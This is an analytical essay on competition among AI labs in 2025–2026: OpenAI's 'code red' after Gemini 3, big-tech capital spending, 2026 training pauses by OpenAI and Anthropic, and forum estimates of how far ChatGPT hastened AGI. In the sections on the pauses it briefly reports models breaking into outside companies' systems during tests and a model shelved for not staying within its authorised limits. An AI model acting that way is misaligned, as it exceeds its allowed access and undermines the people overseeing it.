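Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. Unlike R1, it took first place on Epoch's index. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Altman warned his staff to expect "rough vibes", then sent the memo declaring the emergency on 1 December.

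Altman asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and postponed other work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists advertising and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) among the postponed projects. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds a personal assistant called Pulse and agents for health care and shopping, and says Altman wrote of delaying the projects, not scrapping them. These reports rely on his memo and on unnamed people.

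OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. OpenAI denied that the release was a reply to Google, though it looked like one. Executives told reporters they had worked on the model for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn pointed out that outside testers had already had GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. Altman also promised in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, which supports Kahn's point.

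9to5Mac cites an earlier report that OpenAI had brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by at least a few weeks. This is consistent with the evidence that the model already existed, because OpenAI could have finished it at its own pace and then hurried the last stage. OpenAI would rather not admit to hurrying, since it has to persuade people that it tests its models properly. Gemini 3 therefore most likely led OpenAI to launch GPT-5.2 a few weeks early. The standard version of GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points on Epoch's index.

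OpenAI soon resumed the postponed projects. Rogelberg described the code red as an eight-week mandate. By mid-December, Altman expected to end it in January because Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared (Windows Central). OpenAI launched a health service within ChatGPT on 7 January 2026 and began testing advertisements on 9 February.

A lab can respond to a rival by moving a release date, reassigning staff, or adding people and computing power. OpenAI did the first two. Reassigning staff can speed up progress at the frontier without new hiring if engineers leave advertising to work on better models. But OpenAI's code red was meant to improve ChatGPT as a product, and it delayed other projects, including agents, which the labs consider one of the main routes to more capable AI. It may even have slowed OpenAI's research on agents for a few weeks.

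In his interview with Kantrowitz, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, Altman called such emergencies "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent" and expected one or two a year. That makes each one look less important, but it also suggests that they understate competitive pressure. A lab that always expects a rival to catch up will already be working faster, so its pace won't visibly change when the rival does.

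### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Budgets are a better sign of added work, because a company that buys more chips can train more models. The four largest spenders together invested about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025, and they planned to invest far more in 2026. The plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the 2025 figures come from the companies' results. Microsoft's figure covers the calendar year and includes leased equipment, so it is not comparable with the smaller totals given earlier for its financial years.

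| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, as planned in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 410 | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter of 2026 the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion. If they keep to their plans, they will spend at most $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, so spending would level off for that quarter.

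Executives have given three main reasons for all this, and one is the fear of investing too little. Sundar Pichai said in July 2024 that for Google the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than that of over-investing, since it could find other uses for spare data centres. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This reason is the closest to competitive pressure, because being late does a company the most harm when another is early, though neither man named a rival.

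They have talked more often about customers. When Alphabet raised its spending plan for 2025 to $85 billion in July of that year, it cited demand for its cloud services, which rent computing power to other companies. The latest results support this explanation. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, grew by 48%.

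The third reason is a shortage of capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of data-centre capacity for many quarters and no longer expected to catch up soon. A year later the shortage was reducing its spending. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, but analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to the Israeli news report *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, published by ynet. Fitzgerald attributes the $5 billion cut in Microsoft's plan for the year to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. While chips, buildings and power are short, a company that raises its budget under pressure may still get no extra capacity for some time.

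### Other explanations for the money

Revenue growth explains much of the rise in spending, but not all of it. Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $62 billion higher than a year earlier, while Alphabet planned to raise its capital expenditure by about $109 billion. Alphabet spent more cash than it took in for two quarters in a row. Customer demand also partly reflects competition among labs, because labs are among the largest customers. When OpenAI rents more chips from Microsoft to keep up with Google, Microsoft records this as customer demand. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted orders.

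Capital has been plentiful. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This borrowing made the plans for 2026 possible, but the companies had paid for the increases of 2024 and early 2025 mostly out of their own profits. They also kept spending when investors objected, and Alphabet's plan evidently did not depend on investors' enthusiasm. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value on 29 October 2026 after reporting slower growth in advertising, but it kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

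A US tax law of July 2025 also encouraged spending by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they bought it, which made chips cheaper after tax. The law applied to every large buyer at once, so it could have led them all to spend more without reacting to each other.

The remaining motive is belief in the technology. Managers who expect AI to transform the economy will build data centres even without competitors. But they base this belief partly on what other labs have achieved. If someone at Amazon concluded from Gemini 3 that larger training runs are still worthwhile, Amazon's next data centre is a response to Google, though not one driven by fear.

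### What budget revisions would have to look like

Total spending has grown too smoothly to settle the question. In February 2026 Epoch projected that five large companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Gemini 3 left no visible bump. But the companies had ordered much of what they paid for that quarter long before, so changes in their plans tell us more than their payments do. These changes would favour competitive pressure over the other explanations if:

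- they came in the first results after a rival's surprise, and not in the quarter before it
- the company with most to lose from that rival raised its plan most
- the increase was larger than its own orders and revenue called for
- companies with the same tax rules and borrowing costs, but no product in competition with that rival, left their plans alone.

The 2025 revisions mostly fail this test. Alphabet raised its spending plan in July and again in October, to between $91 billion and $93 billion, and Amazon's plan reached $125 billion in October. These increases came at least five months after R1 and before Gemini 3. Alphabet's July increase also came just after the tax law. The plans announced at the start of 2026, the first after Gemini 3, fit even worse. Alphabet, which had just taken the lead, planned to roughly double its spending, while Amazon planned an increase of about 53%. Microsoft,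 which had a large stake in OpenAI and therefore in ChatGPT, was estimated to be adding about 19%, although the figure was much higher by July.

Meta is the exception, because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so cloud orders can't explain its budget. In April 2025, the month Llama 4 disappointed, it raised the top of its planned spending range from $65 billion to $72 billion. That summer it hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. Meta had fallen behind and spent heavily to catch up, much like the disk-drive makers that Lerner studied. But it was trying to catch up with several labs, not just the leader, and its own products also need a lot of computing power, as it warned investors again in October 2026.

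Because there are only four companies and they all report in the same few weeks, no one can cleanly separate these causes. Competitive pressure probably raised overall spending, but nothing in the revisions links the increase to whichever lab was ahead.

### Pressure from everyone, or new directions from a few

The best argument that no single lab matters any longer is that OpenAI declared the same kind of emergency over R1, which was behind its own models, as over Gemini 3, which was ahead. It was reacting to the prospect of losing users, who can switch to a cheaper model as well as to a better one. If one lab had dropped out in 2026, its competitors would still have had each other to fear, along with free models only four months behind the frontier. In the simple contest described earlier, when one of five equal labs drops out, the field loses less than a third of that lab's share, and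 in 2026 the labs were closer to equal than at any time since GPT-4.

The opposing argument is that labs can be close together because they are following the same one. Cyclists in a line ride within a metre of each other, but the gap doesn't show how fast they would go if the front rider pulled out. OpenAI had the first large language model that other labs set out to match, the first chatbot that the public took up, and the first reasoning model. Each time, other labs followed within months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If one lab's idea can speed up the whole field that much, a few weeks' lead on a leaderboard is a poor measure of what the lab contributes.

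The dates weaken this last point a little. Epoch AI places the change five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, although METR's separate measure, the length of task that models can complete, began rising faster in October 2024, just after that release. OpenAI may not always go first, either. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch. The leader can therefore change without undermining the argument, which requires only that few labs are in a position to open a given direction and that the others would be slow to find it.

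The two arguments can both be true, because the first is about competitive pressure and the second is about a leader showing rivals what is feasible. OpenAI's emergencies show that a lab no longer needs a leader to feel pressure to move quickly, but they don't show how long Google or Anthropic would have taken to commit to reasoning models without OpenAI's example.

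## What did rivals do when leading labs held back in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training runs. Anthropic also kept a finished model from the public for months, and OpenAI dropped a planned release. Their rivals' response is the closest thing to a test of the pacesetter effect. If the effect is large, those rivals should have slowed down too.

### The pauses and what followed

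The table covers the eight weeks after rivals could first have read about each decision. Anthropic's latest delay is too recent for a full eight weeks, so its row stops at 3 December.

| Public from | Lab | What it halted | What continued | Length | What rivals did in the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Use by about 50 partners; sale of other Claude models | About four months, from February to June | Meta released Muse Spark; OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and planned a restricted cybersecurity product |
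| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run | Launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | Two weeks; the large run resumed on 28 August | Anthropic reported a pause of its own, then released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5; Meta disclosed a delay; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Sale of existing models | Unclear on 1 December | Google released four Gemini 4 models; Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 but put off a pretraining run |
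| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Permanent for that version | As in the row above |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model; later, general release of some newer models | Smaller-scale research; launch of Fable 5.2 | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and proposed limits on superintelligence |

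Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but told nobody outside the company until April. It then gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers could use them. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts the number of partners at roughly 50, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. Amodei disclosed the February date on X in October, after the critic Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he said the safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were not ready until June. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

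OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents involving its own models. In July it stopped training one of the models that had broken into another company's systems, according to Inc. Russia. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described as a shift of resources towards safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quoted the company as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

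As reported, the September halt was broader. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing most work with its most capable models after further incidents. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had either resumed some training by then or done most of the work on that model before the pause.

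Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had recently chosen to wait "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave better alignment as another reason. He also announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

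### How much did the labs really stop?

Outsiders cannot check the length of Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining begins. A reader replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The prospectus is some reassurance, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in one. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that the company did move something.

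Anthropic also continued much of its research. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale experiments had continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Even 200 people would be less than 4% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, although they may be a much larger share of those who build new models.

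Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". He is right about rank, since the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted only about seven weeks. The effect on the speed of AI progress looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers, and the AI models that help them, can keep finding improvements while the large run waits.

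The two estimates are compatible. A lab that starts one big run six weeks late may lose its place to a rival while the field hardly slows. Rivals respond to what they can see, and a delay this small gave them little reason to slow down.

OpenAI had another reason to tolerate a pause in September. Demand for Astra had strained its supply of computing power so badly that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead. OpenAI has not said that it used the pause this way, but the possibility makes it harder to know how much OpenAI gave up by pausing.

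### Google, Meta and OpenAI respond

Google showed the least sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and said it ranked first on a test of coding agents. The first of the four came about three weeks after OpenAI's broad halt became public. In September, Google product executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

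But training and testing take so long that Google must have trained most or all of these models before OpenAI's September pause. The autumn releases therefore show that Google did not hold back finished models when OpenAI paused. They don't show whether Google trained its next models faster or more slowly, and only its 2027 releases will show that.

Spending plans give an earlier hint about the future, but the large technology companies barely changed theirs in late October, a month after OpenAI's second pause. This doesn't show whether the pacesetter effect is large, because a company that expects its rival back within weeks has no reason to redesign a budget that covers years of construction.

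In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to an ETV Bharat report of 15 September. Meta had therefore held something back in the same season as OpenAI, but Zuckerberg presented the delay as Meta's own decision and as a reason why labs did not have to slow down together.

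OpenAI replied to Amodei's essay of 30 November within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. They also wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that "competition drives progress". They announced no new halt to match Anthropic's and instead cited their September pause, which they said had seriously hurt OpenAI's competitiveness, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

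OpenAI's limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, and labs would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new capability level. OpenAI suggested defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as reasoning. Until the labs agree on a measure, rivals cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping to such a limit, so they have little reason to slow down because of it.

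### Less pressure, a warning and an opening

A rival that hears of a pause may relax because it has less to fear, take the pause as a warning about the technology, or hurry because it sees a chance to overtake. These responses can cancel out, so a rival that appears to carry on unchanged may be reacting in more than one way.

Competitive pressure cannot have eased much. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-6 Astra throughout its August pause, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after telling investors about its delay. Customers could still leave one lab for another, so one lab's delay gave its rivals little reason to slow down. When Anthropic held back Mythos in February and March, rivals did not know about the pause and so could not respond to it.

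Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining is the best candidate for a case where one lab's pause eased the pressure on another. It came at about the time that OpenAI had halted much of its most advanced work. Roger Dearnaley, in another reply to StanislavKrym's post, suggested that this was part of the reason. He argued that Anthropic could wait with less risk of falling behind because OpenAI had slowed by roughly the same amount, and Chinese labs were losing ground now that American companies had made it harder to copy their models' answers. If he was right, OpenAI's pause made it easier for Anthropic to pause, as the pacesetter claim predicts. The dates fit, but Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons, and Dearnaley was guessing at its motives from outside.

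In an earlier case, two labs paused close together. On 31 August, thirteen days after OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, had found that summer that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so it had its own reason to pause, regardless of what OpenAI did.

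The warning effect is easier to see. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about the model, and OpenAI said it would release its own cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. In September, OpenAI's accident alarmed Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause had. Amodei said the July break-in and AI's growing contribution to its own development had convinced him that the field must slow down, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

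Anthropic gave defenders time to repair their software by keeping Mythos from the public, but announcing the model still showed the companies most able to build one that it was feasible. Two days later, in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) expected three to five companies to be able to build a similar model within months. Google was also one of the partners with access to Mythos.

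OpenAI took the lead while Anthropic held back. It released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, when Mythos was still closed to the public, and went to the top of Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, only matched it. If the model Anthropic had in February was already as good as Fable 5, releasing it immediately would have put Anthropic ahead for between eight and twelve weeks. Anthropic had probably improved the model by June, so the true figure may be lower. This estimate is roughly consistent with Amodei's claim to have given up much of a lead of several months.

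Observers disagree about how large the lead was. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead but did not speed up the field's overall trend. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the comparison meant much. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos was a real jump, because earlier Claude models scored lower on indices like Naam's than their ability warranted, and Mythos did not.

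There is no sign that OpenAI worked faster to exploit the delay. OpenAI already had a large new base model, codenamed Spud, close to release before Anthropic's announcement, and it could not have trained GPT-5.5 Pro from scratch in the sixteen days between the two events. Anthropic's restraint changed which lab was first to release its model to the public that spring, but it probably had little effect on when OpenAI's model was ready.

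Much the same happened in October. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic passed it within two weeks. OpenAI released a new flagship before the end of November. A lab that pauses briefly can lose its rank for a few weeks, and that prospect may be enough to discourage a longer pause.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The risk is serious because customers move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic said in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping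 cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

### The three-month pause that nobody tried

In June 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that Anthropic should stop first and alone. Anthropic had just published an essay on AI that builds itself. The essay favoured a slowdown but said Anthropic could not pause by itself because less cautious companies would overtake it. The contributor thought this reasoning ignored how a pause would affect everyone else.

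Under the proposal, Anthropic would stop all work on capabilities for about three months and put everyone on safety. It would let outsiders check that it had stopped, say publicly that the field risked building an AI nobody could control, and ask the other labs to join it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow, because the leaders of both had said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might carry on, but three months would be too short for them to catch up by much. Politicians would also take notice, as they had when Anthropic withheld Mythos. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency had responded to Mythos by calling for a national AI safety institute.

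Other participants were doubtful. One thought that Anthropic could make such a move only once, and that the move was very unlikely to set off a worldwide pause. The proposal relied on the precedent of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, which seemed to gain it customers. A critic replied that it was much harder to see how halting all improvement to its products would help its revenue. Another participant answered such doubts by asking what the alternative was, arguing that if making AI safe turned out to be easy, whichever lab overtook Anthropic would manage it too, and if it was very hard, it would not matter which lab failed.

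Anthropic's delay in November was much weaker than this proposal.

| | Proposed in June | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About three months | At least six weeks |
| Work halted | All development of capabilities | One pretraining run and some general releases |
| Staff | Everyone moves to safety | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving |
| Outside checks | Offered as part of the pause | None on the dates |
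| Request to others | Rival labs should pause too | Congress should pass a law |

When a lab that led a prominent index publicly delayed its next model, OpenAI responded with a statement of principles, and Google had just finished releasing four models. These events of the autumn do not refute the June argument, but they count against a more hopeful version of it, in which even a modest unilateral step would get the other leading labs to follow.

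The labs' statements and pauses also bear on the claim that rivals would stop if others did. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on the company's appeals for restraint. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary slowdown with other labs and acknowledged that agreement might be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui. Amodei published his first pacing essay the next day. Both men therefore wanted a common slowdown before either had offered one to the other, and by the end of the autumn each had paused some work for his own reasons. But they reached no agreement that obliged one lab to stop if another paused.

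Part of the difficulty was legal. Amodei thought that American labs would need an exemption from competition law before they could agree on limits to progress. Altman disagreed, at least about the first steps. He wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption before improving public confidence in their safety work, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He defined pacing as accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but wrote that "we do not mean 'stopping'".

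The stock market's reaction doesn't show what a pause would cost either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but that doesn't confirm the June contributor's hope that investors would forgive a pause. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the company to its global indices that day, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

### Evaluators spread faster than restraint

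The labs were much quicker to copy a safety practice than a delay. In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee. They could publish their findings, and the company could not suppress them merely for being unfavourable. Altman called it "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommended similar steps across the industry.

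This is the strongest recent example of the Race to the Top, though Altman had reasons to agree that were unrelated to Anthropic's lead. OpenAI was under scrutiny for its security incidents and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it needed to reassure people anyway. It was also unclear how much he had promised. In his longer statement days later, he wrote more loosely that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors".

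Hosting an outside evaluator is also a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than delaying a model. A company can give an evaluator a desk and a pass without postponing any model, and doing so may attract customers and recruits. Infobae observed in September that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to be watched, while every step that would slow it down depended on other companies or governments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same division in the prospectus, where Anthropic offered to host evaluators but wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's pretraining delay went slightly further than that position, since the company did not wait for anyone else to agree.

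Restricted release has spread too. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Mythos the first language model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a lab had initially withheld from the public entirely. By the end of September, OpenAI had limited the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group, and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access. The labs also had some commercial reasons to restrict access. Big Technology asked in April whether "most dangerous" was becoming another way to say "most powerful", and whether the labs simply lacked the chips to serve everyone. A lab that restricts access can still use the model in its own research, so the practice protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing development.

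Fewer labs have adopted the practices that would slow their research. In November Anthropic barred itself from using any new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training, and Amodei asked Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. That is several times the effect of the pretraining delay. OpenAI's statement of the same day contained no matching rule. OpenAI instead offered its own practice of writing a safety case, an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning. Altman hoped that other labs would build on it.

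The labs have copied one another's promises of restraint before. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Perrigo reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued similar policies. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of releasing a model before it had met one of its original conditions, and Anthropic replied that it had since revised the policy. Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, by which time it had trained its first Mythos-class model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer promise to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

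## How many weeks or months have people attributed to one release or one lab?

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, one of the smallest figures in a debate that goes back to early 2023. At the other extreme, a forum commenter guessed that the world would gain five to ten years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. Many of the numbers come from comment threads on LessWrong and related forums. The people who wrote them often agree on how a release affected investment or rivals' products, but disagree about how much sooner advanced AI will arrive as a result.

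### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

The most detailed exchange began as an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the technique, defended his 2017–2020 work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

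Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not persuaded. In the comments, he guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, so a large effect from ChatGPT would count against Christiano's research.

Christiano thought the figure was unreasonable. People could equally credit OpenAI's existence, Google's early reluctance to build larger language models, or Microsoft's willingness to invest. If each had an effect as large as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, he argued, together they would explain far more variation in AI investment than actually occurred. He also expected that the public would sooner or later discover how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out.

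Habryka defended his number in four steps:

1. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
2. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. He attributed about half of that variation to whether AI products took off, which left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
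4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano was happy to accept the $10 billion, which was only 2% to 5% of that total. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each can account for the difference, because 100 × 10² = 100². Effects of $10 billion are therefore less remarkable than he had suggested.

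Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2% to 5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka gave the same money more weight and estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of it would go directly towards building AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as effective as the average dollar of AI investment. He also expected the new money to attract more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

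| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | Accepts about $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Share of the 2023 total | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Effect of each dollar | No extra weight | 3 to 5 times the average |
| Other effects | Some further acceleration | More investment follows; small chance of a huge effect |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Neither of them showed a calculation for the last row. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's weighting of three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which explains much of the gap but not all of it. The small chance of a huge effect could easily explain the rest. For example, a 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years adds about five weeks to the average.

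Christiano traced his disagreement with Habryka to a more general difference. He tends to think that fundamentals, such as what the technology can do, determine how fast it develops, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and individual decisions. Someone who shares Christiano's view will put nearly every estimate of this kind at a few weeks.

A later comment, apparently by Habryka, raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after UBS published an estimate of how many people used the chatbot. That would increase the figures above to $15 billion and 12 to 24 weeks.

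### Checking the guess against what companies spent

Stanford's AI Index later put worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2023 at about $189 billion, just below Habryka's range. But that figure includes acquisitions and leaves out what companies like Google and Microsoft spend on their own AI, which Habryka included. Adding the four largest technology companies' $141 billion of capital expenditure to about $96 billion of private investment in AI companies gives about $237 billion, a total closer to his definition.

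| Total for 2023 | Amount | $10 billion as a share | The same, weighted 3 to 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's guess | $200–500 billion | 2–5% | 6–25% |
| AI Index, corporate investment | $189 billion | 5.3% | 16–26% |
| Private investment plus four companies' capital expenditure | $237 billion | 4.2% | 13–21% |

The last total is only a rough check because it includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out researchers' salaries. But Habryka's guess at the total was accurate enough for this estimate. The better figures put ChatGPT's share at about 4% to 5%, near the top of his range. By Christiano's reckoning, that still amounts to no more than about two weeks.

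The $10 billion figure is harder to check. Private investment in generative AI rose by roughly $22 billion in 2023, but about $10 billion of that was Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which the two companies were already discussing before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT would have to account for most of the remaining $12 billion or so to reach $10 billion. However, the investment total leaves out the staff and computing power that Google and others moved to chatbots.

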